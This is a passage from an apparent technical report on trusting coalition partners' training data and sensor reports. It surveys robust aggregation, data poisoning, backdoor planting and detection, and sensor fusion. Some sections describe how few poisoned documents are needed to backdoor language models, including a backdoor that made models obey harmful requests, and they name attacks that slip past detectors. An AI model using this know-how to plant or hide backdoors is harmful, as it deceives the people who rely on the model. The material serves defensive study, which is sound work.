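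Small groups of hospitals that train models together have the same problem. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight ways of merging model updates, including a plain average and medians, on data from real groups of four and six medical centres. With four members and two attackers, none of the seven methods designed to resist attack met its own mathematical conditions.

Giving members votes in proportion to their data creates another risk. In a group of six skin clinics, one held 53.4% of the training images. Under a median weighted by data, that clinic alone decided the result, even when all six were honest. When it attacked, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points more than if it had left. With equal votes, the attack itself lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, and losing the clinic's honest data lowered it by 7.5. A coalition in which the US supplies most of the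 pictures should expect something similar. If votes follow data, Kish and Britain are relying on the US to be honest, even if the votes are combined with a median.

### Honest partners who differ

The 2020 guarantee also assumes that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. Coalition partners would need to have the same terrain, weather, cameras and labelling rules. Otherwise, the filter can reject Kish's mountain pictures as unusual even if every label is right.

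More data cannot always solve this. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) contains a short proof for any group of three or more. Suppose five partners report the average speed of trucks in their regions, and exactly one is lying. Three report 50 km/h, one reports 46 and one reports 54. If the partner reporting 54 is lying, the honest average is 49. If the partner reporting 46 is lying, the honest average is 51. The reports are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which average is right, even though four of the five partners are honest and even if each measured a million trucks.

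Honest differences also reduce the number of corrupt partners that a coalition can tolerate. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, give the limit on the corrupt share as:

1/(*B*² + 2)

At each step of training, each partner's data yields a change to the model's weights. *B* describes how far the changes from honest partners can spread out, relative to the size of their average change. The limit on the fraction of corrupt partners is the familiar one half if *B* is 0, one third if *B* is 1, and one sixth if *B* is 2. A coalition of three reaches the one-third limit with a single corrupt member. These are worst-case limits, so a particular coalition may do better, but "fewer than half" is too optimistic a planning rule for partners with different terrain.

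Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, calculate that the error of a common model cannot in general fall below a level proportional to √*ε* × *h*, however much data each partner supplies. Here *ε* is the corrupt share of sources, and *h* is the typical difference between the model that best fits one honest partner's data and the average model. If a quarter of the sources are corrupt, √*ε* is 0.5, and if only 4% are, it is still 0.2. The product √*ε* × *h* is zero if no sources are corrupt or if honest partners do not differ.

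A partner that wants a model for its own region has better prospects. Tian and colleagues show that the model's error need not be much worse than that of a model trained on the partner's data alone, because their method lets the partner draw on the others only as far as their data agrees with its own. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a related result by Qiao for honest sources that share labelling rules but see different inputs. Even when some other sources are corrupt, a receiver can learn a good model for each honest source, but it cannot reliably learn one model for all of them. The Americans may therefore be wise to build separate models for the plain and the mountains.

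Tian and colleagues also found a weakness in filters that score each source separately, including the 2020 filter. With limited data, each honest source's estimate is off by a random amount in a random direction. Corrupt sources can make errors of ordinary size that all point in the same direction, so each source looks normal but together they pull the average away from the truth. In a simplified problem with *d* quantities to estimate, this can make the error from corruption about √*d* times the theoretical minimum. The method Tian and colleagues propose looks for a direction in which the sources as a group are too spread out, and removes those that contribute most to the spread. This should be more useful for comparing hundreds of cameras than for comparing three countries, because three points give little information about what spread is normal.

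Malkani measured what honest members lose to defenses against attackers when nobody attacks. In the group of four heart hospitals, the Swiss one had only 30 patients in the training data and the most unusual updates. Methods that gave members equal votes and discounted outliers left it with between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence. In the skin group, the clinic with most of the data had the unusual updates, and a median gave it less than half of an equal share. Accuracy in that group fell from 49.6% with a plain average to 44.3% with the median, and to 23.2% with a method that picks one member's update each round.

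The same thing happened in one of Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments with Amazon reviews. When the task was to judge book reviews, their method gave less weight to reviews of USB drives and meal replacements, which were genuine but not very useful for the task. A low weight therefore shows that data differs from the reference data, and the receiver needs other evidence before it accuses anyone.

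The Americans can make the comparison fairer by first translating Kish's labels into their own vocabulary, then comparing mountain pictures only with mountain pictures and infrared pictures only with infrared ones. If Kish's data still stands out, honest differences are a less likely explanation. But each comparison then has fewer examples and perhaps only one other source, so a majority is harder to find.

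### Reference data that lacks the partner's region

Trusted reference data removes the need for an honest majority, but only for the conditions it covers. If it all comes from the coastal plain, it has the same weakness as a test set from there, and the weighting method will probably give Kish's mountain pictures too little weight for a model meant for the mountains. Adjusting *λ* won't help, because the method chooses *λ* by testing on the same coastal pictures.

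The discrepancy may also be unable to separate true mountain labels from false ones. If the receiver allows models complex enough to learn separate rules for plains and mountains, one of them will agree with the reference labels on the plain and disagree with Kish's labels in the mountains, so the discrepancy will be large whether Kish's labels are right or wrong. Konstantinov and Lampert limited this problem by using simple models. In the animal test, the models' input was 100 numbers that an existing neural network had extracted from each picture. A receiver that copies this approach also has to trust that network.

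The best remedy is a small set of reference pictures from the mountains. The Amazon test suggests that even 100 examples can be useful, but they give only a rough measurement. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, the chance variation in measured accuracy is about 4 percentage points with 100 pictures, compared with 1.3 with 1,000. The discrepancy varies more, because it is the largest gap over many models. With 100 pictures, a check could reveal that Kish has swapped "truck" and "tank", but probably not that it has mislabelled one ambulance in 20.

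American analysts could make the reference set by relabelling a random sample of Kish's own pictures. This takes little effort and tests the labels directly, but the Americans still have to trust that Kish's pictures are real and typical of the region. If they fly their own drone over the mountains instead, they do not need to trust Kish for any of the reference data. A few flights will cover only some roads in one season, so the Americans should choose the routes themselves and not tell Kish which ones they flew.

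## Deliberately poisoned data and model updates

If an intruder in Kish's archive plants the backdoor that makes a model label a tank with a painted mark as a tractor, even reference pictures from the right mountains will not reveal it unless they include a marked tank.

### Errors, sabotage and backdoors

An ordinary accuracy test can detect both random labelling errors and false labels aimed at one kind of vehicle, such as the armoured ambulances, if the test set includes the affected vehicles. It usually won't detect a backdoor, because the attacker wants the model to work well until the trigger appears.

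An intruder can plant a backdoor simply by copying some tank pictures, adding a mark to each and labeling them "tractor". During training, the model learns to label marked tanks as tractors because the mark is the easiest way to tell them from ordinary tanks. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used marks as small as one pixel. With 250 altered pictures in a class of about 5,000, their models gave the attacker's label to about 90% of marked test pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 92–93%, the same as without the attack.

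*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the same contrast for several simpler classifiers that recognise handwritten digits or clothing. Flipping labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of marked pictures but lowered accuracy on unmarked pictures by at most 3.3 percentage points, even though the attacker controlled up to a fifth of the training data.

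American analysts who relabel a sample of Kish's pictures may find a tank labelled "tractor", but could easily take it for an honest mistake. In a *clean-label* attack, every label is correct. The attacker adds the mark only to pictures of real tractors, and may also alter them slightly to make the tractor harder for a model to recognise. The model then learns to rely on the mark, and later calls a marked tank a tractor. Relabelling doesn't detect this, and neither does a signature check if the attacker altered the pictures before Kish signed them.

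### How few poisoned examples are enough

An attacker may need about the same number of poisoned examples no matter how much good data is in the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on large language models (LLMs), which learn to continue a piece of text, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

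The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each made of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The largest models were trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

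The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model. The backdoor made a model obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made models write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and they did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 250-document finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, although ExecutiveGov, an American trade publication, has reported that 250 documents can backdoor a language model of any size.

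Image models can need even fewer examples. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered about 50 of 50,000 pictures to plant a backdoor that worked more than 80% of the time.

A receiver should therefore consider the number of poisoned examples as well as their share. If 250 of Kish's 6,000 pictures are poisoned, a random sample of 200 will contain about eight of them. If Kish sends 60,000 pictures and 250 are poisoned, a sample of the same size has a 43% chance of containing none. A limit on the noise rate does not help either, because 250 wrong labels in 60,000 is a rate of only 0.4%.

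Anthropic sees one advantage for the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the receiver decides how to inspect the data and the model trained on it.

### Looking for poison inside the model

The simplest inspection is *outlier removal*. Software turns each picture labelled "tractor" into a list of numbers, averages the lists and removes the pictures furthest from the average. This catches damaged files and some obvious mistakes. But snow or a different camera can change a picture much more than an attacker's small mark does, so the software may discard clean mountain pictures and keep the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues found that clean and poisoned pictures overlapped heavily when they measured distance in the raw pictures.

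The two groups separated better inside a trained model. As a model processes a picture, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the picture's *internal representation*. A backdoored model has learned that the mark matters, so its later layers tend to exaggerate it. Tran and colleagues used this in a test they called *spectral signatures*:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
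2. For each label, collect the representations of all the pictures with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each picture by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

In experiments, the method removed most or all of the poisoned pictures, and the backdoor then worked barely more often than in a model trained on clean data. The receiver must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, each clean class loses 375 good pictures.

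The mathematical guarantee also gets weaker as the poison gets rarer. Let *ε* be the poisoned share of a class, and let *σ* be the most that clean or poisoned representations spread out in any direction. The method is sure to separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least:

6*σ*²/*ε*

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11*σ* apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24*σ* apart if 1% is. The method may still work at smaller distances.

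*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed *activation clustering* at about the same time. This method divides each class into two groups instead of scoring pictures one by one. Software takes the representations from the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few numbers and splits them into the two tightest clusters. In a clean class, the clusters tend to be about equal in size. In a poisoned class, over 99% of the poisoned data ended up in a separate cluster, usually the smaller one. An analyst can then look at a mosaic of the pictures in the small cluster and easily see if, for example, pictures labelled as tractors all show tanks.

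The method assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned. It could also wrongly flag clean data from a partner like Kish. If a tenth of the tractor pictures come from the mountains, they may form their own small cluster, although Chen and colleagues had some success with classes that contained natural subgroups.

Attackers soon found ways around both tests. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures whose representations inside the model are close to those of clean pictures. Although the researchers specified which class to search, the spectral signatures test flagged 135 of 800 pictures and in most trials caught none of the 100 poisoned ones. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) presents attacks designed to keep clean and poisoned representations close together, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data.

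Poisoned data is also harder to detect when classes differ greatly in size, and a coalition is likely to have thousands of pictures of trucks and few of rocket launchers. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested activation clustering on handwritten digits with a simple backdoor. The method found 62% of the poison when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, 32% when it was 100 times the size, and almost none at 200 times. Another detector still found all the poison at 100 times, but it also flagged 84% of the clean pictures. The attack also became easier as the classes became more unequal.

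Lin and colleagues' own method tests each picture separately. It adds random noise to the picture several times and measures how much the model's probabilities change. A trigger usually still works despite the noise, so the probabilities for a poisoned picture stay unusually steady. The method uses clean pictures to set a threshold that limits the expected rate of false alarms.

### The strongest recent results

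Yang and colleagues' SCR method, published in November 2026, uses a small set of trusted pictures, 30 per class in the main tests. For each suspect picture, software finds the weighted blend of trusted pictures with the same label that comes closest to the suspect picture's internal representation. It then subtracts the blend, leaving the part of the representation that the trusted pictures cannot reproduce.

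A picture with a large remainder may only be unusual, but if many pictures in one class have remainders that point in the same direction, they may share a trigger. The software flags any class where this common shift is far stronger than the median across classes. It then removes the pictures in that class that lie further along the shift than trusted pictures normally do.

The table gives averages over 12 attacks on the first collection and nine on each of the others. The last column shows the best average among eight rival methods.

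| Collection | Poison found | Clean pictures flagged | Poison found by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.7% | 2.0% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99.9% | 0.4% | 68.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 99.8% | 0.2% | 87.0% |

SCR found at least 98% of the poison in every test, while each competing method failed against at least one attack on every collection. After the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time on average. When they ranked pictures by the size of the remainder instead of its direction, detection fell to 70%, 16% and 25% on the three collections. This is further evidence against relying on plain outlier removal.

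These results are excellent, but the tests were easier than conditions in a coalition would be. The attacker aimed at only one class, and the trusted pictures resembled the clean training data. With 20 types of vehicle, the Americans would need 600 trusted pictures, including some from the mountains. If all 600 came from the coastal plain, the remainders of Kish's pictures might share a direction because the pictures all contain rocks. If Kish had sent mountain pictures of only one vehicle, that class could look poisoned. If it had sent them for every vehicle, all the classes would shift, and a real backdoor in one of them might no longer stand out.

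### Training with and without one source

Comparing the accuracy of models trained with and without Kish's data can expose bad labels but not backdoors, since the receiver has no pictures with the trigger to test on. A more useful check is to train a model without the suspect pictures and then use it to label them. Chen and colleagues count how many of the pictures get their original label (*l*) and how many get the most common other label (*p*). They suggest treating the group as poisoned if *l*/*p* is below 1.

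Suppose Kish sends 800 pictures labelled "tractor", and a model trained without Kish's data classifies 550 of them as tractors and 240 as tanks. The ratio of tractors to tanks is 2.3, so the batch passes. But if clustering first picks out 250 of these pictures, and the model classifies 8 of them as tractors and 240 as tanks, the ratio for this group is 0.03, a clear warning. The comparison therefore works best on small groups that another test or a provenance record has singled out.

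The check misses a clean-label attack because the pictures do show tractors. It can also reject untampered pictures if the model wasn't trained on mountain tractors, so an analyst should look at rejected pictures before anyone accuses Kish.

The Americans could also keep the model trained without Kish's data and run it alongside the main one. If the enemy drives marked tanks into view, the two models will probably give different results for them. The comparison may reveal the backdoor only on the day the enemy uses it, but an operator who sees the difference can still check the picture.

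### A vote among separately trained models

Unlike these tests, which look for poisoned data, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poison that goes undetected. The method divides the training data into *k* separate parts, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. It assigns each picture to a part using only the picture itself, for example the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing one picture therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

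Suppose the Americans train nine models. Seven classify a tank with the painted mark as a "tank", and two classify it as a "tractor". The table shows what happens as an enemy changes more of the models that voted "tank".

| Models changed | Votes for "tank" | Votes for "tractor" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Tank |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Tank |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Tank |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Tractor |

If *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up, the answer is safe against this many added or removed pictures:

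(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2, rounded down

If a tie would go to the runner-up, the formula adds one vote to *n*₂, but the result here is 2 either way. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. The guarantee covers only this one answer, so the Americans must recalculate it for each new picture.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the vote protects against backdoors as well as other poisoning, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. The receiver does not need to know the trigger or have any trusted pictures.

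The drawback is that each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. On handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed pictures. On the ordinary photographs of CIFAR-10, the number was nine, and on German traffic signs it was 20. Real attacks on such models use dozens or hundreds of pictures, so the guarantee alone would not rule out their success, although the vote may withstand more changes than the guarantee covers.

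The guarantee is low partly because it assumes that one bad picture is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. If the three models that are easiest to change in the example need 5, 5 and 8 false labels, the enemy needs 18 to win the vote, so the answer is safe against 17. In the median case on CIFAR-10, ten models assessed this way could withstand up to 26.5% more false labels than 1,000 models. The result covers only changes to labels, and the main experiments used a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks.

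Large improvements on partition voting may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the amount of poisoned data that any training method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the individual models need as little data as possible to learn.

A coalition can also divide the data by source. If the Americans spread 250 poisoned pictures from Kish over nine parts, each part gets about 28, and all nine models might learn the backdoor. If they keep Kish's pictures in one part, the poison reaches only one model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) explains that the data can be grouped in any way that confines each poisoned item to one part, so the guarantee still holds. The formula then counts corrupt partners instead of corrupt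 pictures.

With three partners, however, the vote is safe against one corrupt partner only when all three models agree. Kish's model may also be the only one that recognises vehicles in the mountains, and the other two could outvote it when it is right. Dividing the data by camera or unit gives more votes, but one intruder may then control several of them.

### Examining a finished model

If Kish sends a trained model instead of pictures, the Americans have no data to cluster or divide. They can only search the model for its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each, to test how well such a search works. The examiner could read all the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

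Three methods that used the model's own gradients to construct suspicious inputs never recovered the trigger, but found general ways to make the model misbehave. A simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. No list could include every possible painted mark in every position and colour. Some of the backdoors reacted to a topic instead of a particular word. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, although a model that misbehaves unusually easily deserves suspicion.

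In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argued that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical examination. Their two main ways of building such backdoors depend on different assumptions.

The simpler construction assumes that the examiner can run the model but not read its weights. A malicious trainer adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature, which an attacker can encode in small changes to the input. When the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. An examiner without the private key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so testing will not reveal it if nobody can forge signatures. Someone who could read the weights might notice the added check.

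In the stronger construction, the examiner can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to models that begin by combining each input with fixed random numbers. The trainer uses the agreed method and the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To distinguish these numbers from ones drawn honestly, the examiner would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is infeasible.

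This proof covers few of the models in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies only to networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later constructions for more general networks rely on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that in those constructions, even the models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs.

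*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends secret-pattern backdoors to modern image networks, with a formal guarantee. In one test, the trigger caused a model to classify 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean model. Overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 91%.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs also assume that the attacker controls the training, or at least its random numbers. If Kish only sends pictures and the Americans run the training, the proofs do not apply, though the Americans may still miss a backdoor. If Kish does the training, a clean test report is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

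### When partners send updates

In model sharing mode, every partner sends the server an *update* in each of many training rounds. The update lists the changes that the partner's own data would make to the shared model's weights. The server has to check these updates because it doesn't receive the pictures.

DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* summarises the programme's work on this problem by IBM, the US Army Research Laboratory and Princeton University. The researchers showed that a member could manipulate its update so that the shared model got inputs of the member's choosing wrong, while the update and the model still looked normal. Earlier research had concentrated on *Byzantine sources*, which may send anything, and mostly on attempts to stop the model from learning. The DAIS attacker wants the model to learn well so that the partners will use it.

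One defence is *clipping*. If *u* is an update, ‖*u*‖ its length and *C* the longest length allowed, the server replaces *u* with:

*u* × min(1, *C*/‖*u*‖)

Suppose there are three partners and honest updates have a length of about 1. If Kish sends an update of length 30, a plain average moves the model by about 10 in the direction Kish wants. With *C* set to 1, Kish can move it by at most 1/3. But Kish can repeat this every round, so the total could reach 33 over 100 rounds if the honest updates do not counteract it.

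The DAIS defence combines clipping with *top-k sparsification*, which applies only the *k* largest changes in a round and drops the rest. Together they limit how much an attacker can change each weight and how many weights it can change in a round. The DAIS summary calls the defence provable and says the team tested it at large scale, including against attackers working together. It gives no figures and rates the work at readiness level 3, which usually means an early laboratory demonstration.

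*Robust averaging* replaces the plain average with something less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median of the changes to each weight. If the American, British and Kish changes to one weight are 0.2, 0.3 and 9, the average is about 3.2 and the median is 0.3. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both work best when honest partners agree. If the American change is −0.4 and the British change is 0.6, Kish can send any value in between and its value will be the median. An attacker can therefore avoid being filtered out by staying within the range of honest disagreement. Robust averaging also reduces the influence of honest partners with unusual data, as Malkani found with the hospitals.

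The Americans can also compare each partner's update with one they calculate from data they trust. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The server can give an update less weight as its cosine falls and discard it if the cosine is negative.

This stops an update that would undo what the Americans are trying to teach the model. It is weaker against a backdoor, because Kish can combine a useful update with a harmful one. If the useful part has length 1 and points the same way as the American update, and the harmful part has length 0.5 at right angles to it, the cosine between the combined update and the American one is still 0.89. An honest update from training on mountain pictures could easily score lower. Scaling and comparing updates can limit how fast a backdoor enters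 the model, but cannot show that an update doesn't contain one.

A military network may have no central server to merge model updates. Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty (2019), in *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*, studied poisoning in systems without one. Each member then has to run its own checks, often on updates from only a few neighbours.

Keeping individual updates secret can also interfere with defences against poisoning. DAIS suggests combining its defence with *secure aggregation*, which gives the server the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. The server then cannot take a median or compare Kish's update with its own. The partners would need a way to prove that they had clipped their updates before adding them together.

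Doku and Rawat, in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks On a Federated Learning Edge Computing Network*, propose checking the data on the partner's own device. In this US Army-funded design, a small program examines the data before training and sends the server only a "yes" or "no". The program uses a classifier trained on poisoned and clean examples to judge which of the two the new data resembles more. The design deals with text and focuses on flipped labels, so it doesn't show whether this kind of check would catch backdoors in images. The receiver also has to trust that the partner has not altered the program, or run it on one dataset and trained on another.

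### Pooling data in secure hardware

*Confidential computing* could solve that last problem. It uses a processor with a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trusted computing and AI, the main guarantees are that the hardware can keep the program and its inputs secret and can issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from the inputs it received.

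For joint training, the US, Britain and Kish would first agree on a program and inspect it. Each country would check the hardware's certificate to confirm that the agreed program was running, then encrypt its pictures and send them. The protected area would decrypt the pictures, train the model and release only the finished model. The partners would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program's design, and the model might still reveal something about the pictures.

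This arrangement would restore many checks that model sharing rules out. The program could compare Kish's pictures with secret American reference data, run a detector such as SCR, and train separate models for a vote, all without showing anyone the raw pictures. Because the same program would check the data and train on it, Kish could not swap in another dataset between the two steps or build a backdoor into the training process. The strongest proofs that backdoors can be undetectable require the attacker to have that control over training.

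However, trusted hardware cannot guarantee that the data is true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. The hardware can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, it could certify that the training program had run correctly on everything Kish sent, including 250 marked tanks labelled "tractor".

It would also keep American analysts from looking at the pictures, which is often the quickest way to settle a doubtful case. The partners could agree in advance to let the program release a few dozen flagged pictures to a named analyst. Kish would have to reveal those pictures, but the analyst could see whether the vehicles labeled as tractors had gun barrels.

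## Corroboration between sensors

An analyst can spend an afternoon looking for gun barrels in Kish's pictures but may have only seconds to check a sensor report, so software has to compare the report with what other sensors have detected. *Corroboration* is support for one source's report from another source whose errors are independent of the first source's. The comparison has to deal with sabotage as well as faults, because Cirincione, Verma and colleagues (2018) warn in *Security Issues for Distributed Fusion in Coalition Environments* that attackers can corrupt the data used for fusion or disrupt the links that carry it.

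### The consistency gate

Two honest sensors rarely put a ship in exactly the same place, so the receiver has to know how large a difference is normal. Each track comes with a standard deviation *σ*, the typical size of its error. The square of this is the *variance*. A *consistency gate* divides the squared difference between two positions by the variance expected of that difference:

*d*² = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

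Suppose the American track puts a ship at 0 m along a channel, Kish's puts it at 60 m, and each has a standard deviation of 10 m. The score is 60²/(10² + 10²) = 18. If both tracks followed the same ship and had independent, bell-shaped errors, the score would be below 6.63 in 99% of cases. The software holds Kish's report because 18 is above that limit. A difference of 30 m would score 4.5 and pass.

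The 99% limit is 9.21 for map positions, which have two coordinates. *ModTrack* (Iyer, Roberts and Ayanian, 2026) uses this limit to decide whether detections from different cameras or radars belong to the same object.

A high score does not show which track is wrong, or even that either is. A ship moving at 10 metres per second covers 60 m in six seconds, so Kish's report could be correct but six seconds old. The two tracks could also be of different ships. The software should bring both tracks to the same moment and the same map coordinates before it compares them. Even then, the gate holds back one in 100 correct reports, or about 100 a day from a partner that sends 10,000 a day.

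The score also depends on the error Kish declares. If Kish declares 50 m instead of 10 m, the score falls to 3600/2600, or about 1.4, and the report passes. But fusion weights each position by the inverse of its variance, so the report gets only 1/26 of the weight and moves the fused position by 2.3 m. The table shows the largest effect one passing report can have on the American track.

| Error Kish declares | Largest difference that passes | Largest shift in the fused position |
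|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 26 m | 26 m |
| 10 m | 36 m | 18 m |
| 50 m | 131 m | 5 m |

A liar therefore does the most damage by claiming to be very precise. The Americans can limit the damage by setting a minimum error for each type of sensor, based on their own tests, and using that minimum whenever Kish declares a smaller error.

Several slightly false reports can also add up. After one report has pulled the track 18 m, the fused track has a declared error of 7.1 m, and a second report can pull it another 10 m. American reports would pull it back, but only if they arrive often enough. It is safer to test Kish's reports against a second version of the track that leaves them out.

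Very uncertain tracks cause trouble when several objects are close together. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) explains that such a track can be matched to a report that belongs to another. Suppose a report with a 10 m error is 20 m from a track with a 10 m error and 100 m from a track with a 100 m error. The nearer track scores 2.0 and the distant one 0.99, and the lower score is chosen, so the report goes to the distant track. Iyer and colleagues' tracker adds the logarithm of the combined variance to the score, which penalises uncertain tracks. The totals are then 7.3 for the nearer track and 10.2 for the distant one, so the report goes to the nearer track.

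The reports that pass are also a biased sample. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that accepted reports no longer follow the statistics that engineers use to check whether a tracker is well tuned. If Kish declared 10 m errors but really had 50 m errors, its reports would have an average score of 13 instead of 1. About half would still pass, and those would average only about 2. The Americans would see the size of the problem only if they also counted the held reports.

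### How many bad sensors fusion can tolerate

With more than two sensors, the receiver can check whether most of them agree, as it can with training data when most partners are honest. The share of faulty sensors this check can tolerate is again close to half, but it depends on what the sensors measure and how they fail.

In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports an interval instead of a single value. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are bad, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The fused interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals.

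For example, four partners report how far along a road a truck is, and at most one of them is wrong:

- **US:** 4.0 to 5.0 km
- **Britain:** 4.4 to 5.2 km
- **Australia:** 4.2 to 4.8 km
- **Kish:** 6.0 to 6.4 km

Only the points from 4.4 to 4.8 km lie in at least three intervals. Kish's interval does not touch this range, so Kish must be wrong.

If Kish instead reports 4.9 to 5.5 km, the points from 4.9 to 5.0 km also lie in three intervals. Either Australia or Kish is wrong, but the reports don't show which, so the fused interval grows to 4.4 to 5.0 km to cover both possibilities. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the interval always contains the true value if no more than *f* sensors are bad. It also describes how the interval can jump. Here, as Kish's interval moves towards the others, the upper end of the fused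 interval jumps from 4.8 to 5.0 km when Kish's interval touches the American one. A later method by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids the jump by giving 4.4 to 5.0 km in both cases.

A fused interval can be correct and still too wide to use. If fewer than half the sensors are bad, it is no wider than the widest sensor's interval, but that sensor could be a bad one. If fewer than a third are bad, it is no wider than the widest interval from a good sensor, so keeping this guarantee with one bad sensor requires at least four sensors in total. With only three, suppose the US reports 4.0 to 5.0 km, Britain 4.8 to 5.6 km and Kish, the bad sensor, 0 to 100 km. The fused interval is 4.0 to 5.6 km, which is wider than either good sensor's interval. If the US had rejected Kish's report as too vague, the fused interval would have been 4.8 to 5.0 km.

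Marzullo assumes that sensors fail independently and measure the same quantity at the same moment, and that a good sensor's interval always contains the truth. The last assumption is hard to meet with radar. If each radar's interval contains the truth 99% of the time, at least one of four good radars will give an interval that excludes it in about 4% of cases. Each such error counts toward the number of bad sensors the method can tolerate.

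### Yes-or-no reports

Some sensors only report whether something is there. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) studies a large network of such sensors, each of which sends one answer, with some under an attacker's control. In such a network, each sensor might detect a ship 90% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time, and the corrupt ones might reverse their answers.

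| Corrupt share of sensors | "Yes" answers when a ship is there | "Yes" answers when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 66% | 34% |
| 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With enough sensors, the receiver can still find the ship when an attacker controls 40% of them and makes them lie every time. At 50%, the receiver is blind, because the answers look the same whether or not a ship is there. An attacker with 80% of the sensors can keep the receiver blind by making them lie 62.5% of the time. If they lied every time, 26% of all sensors would report a ship when one was there and 74% when there was none, so a receiver that realised this could reverse the result.

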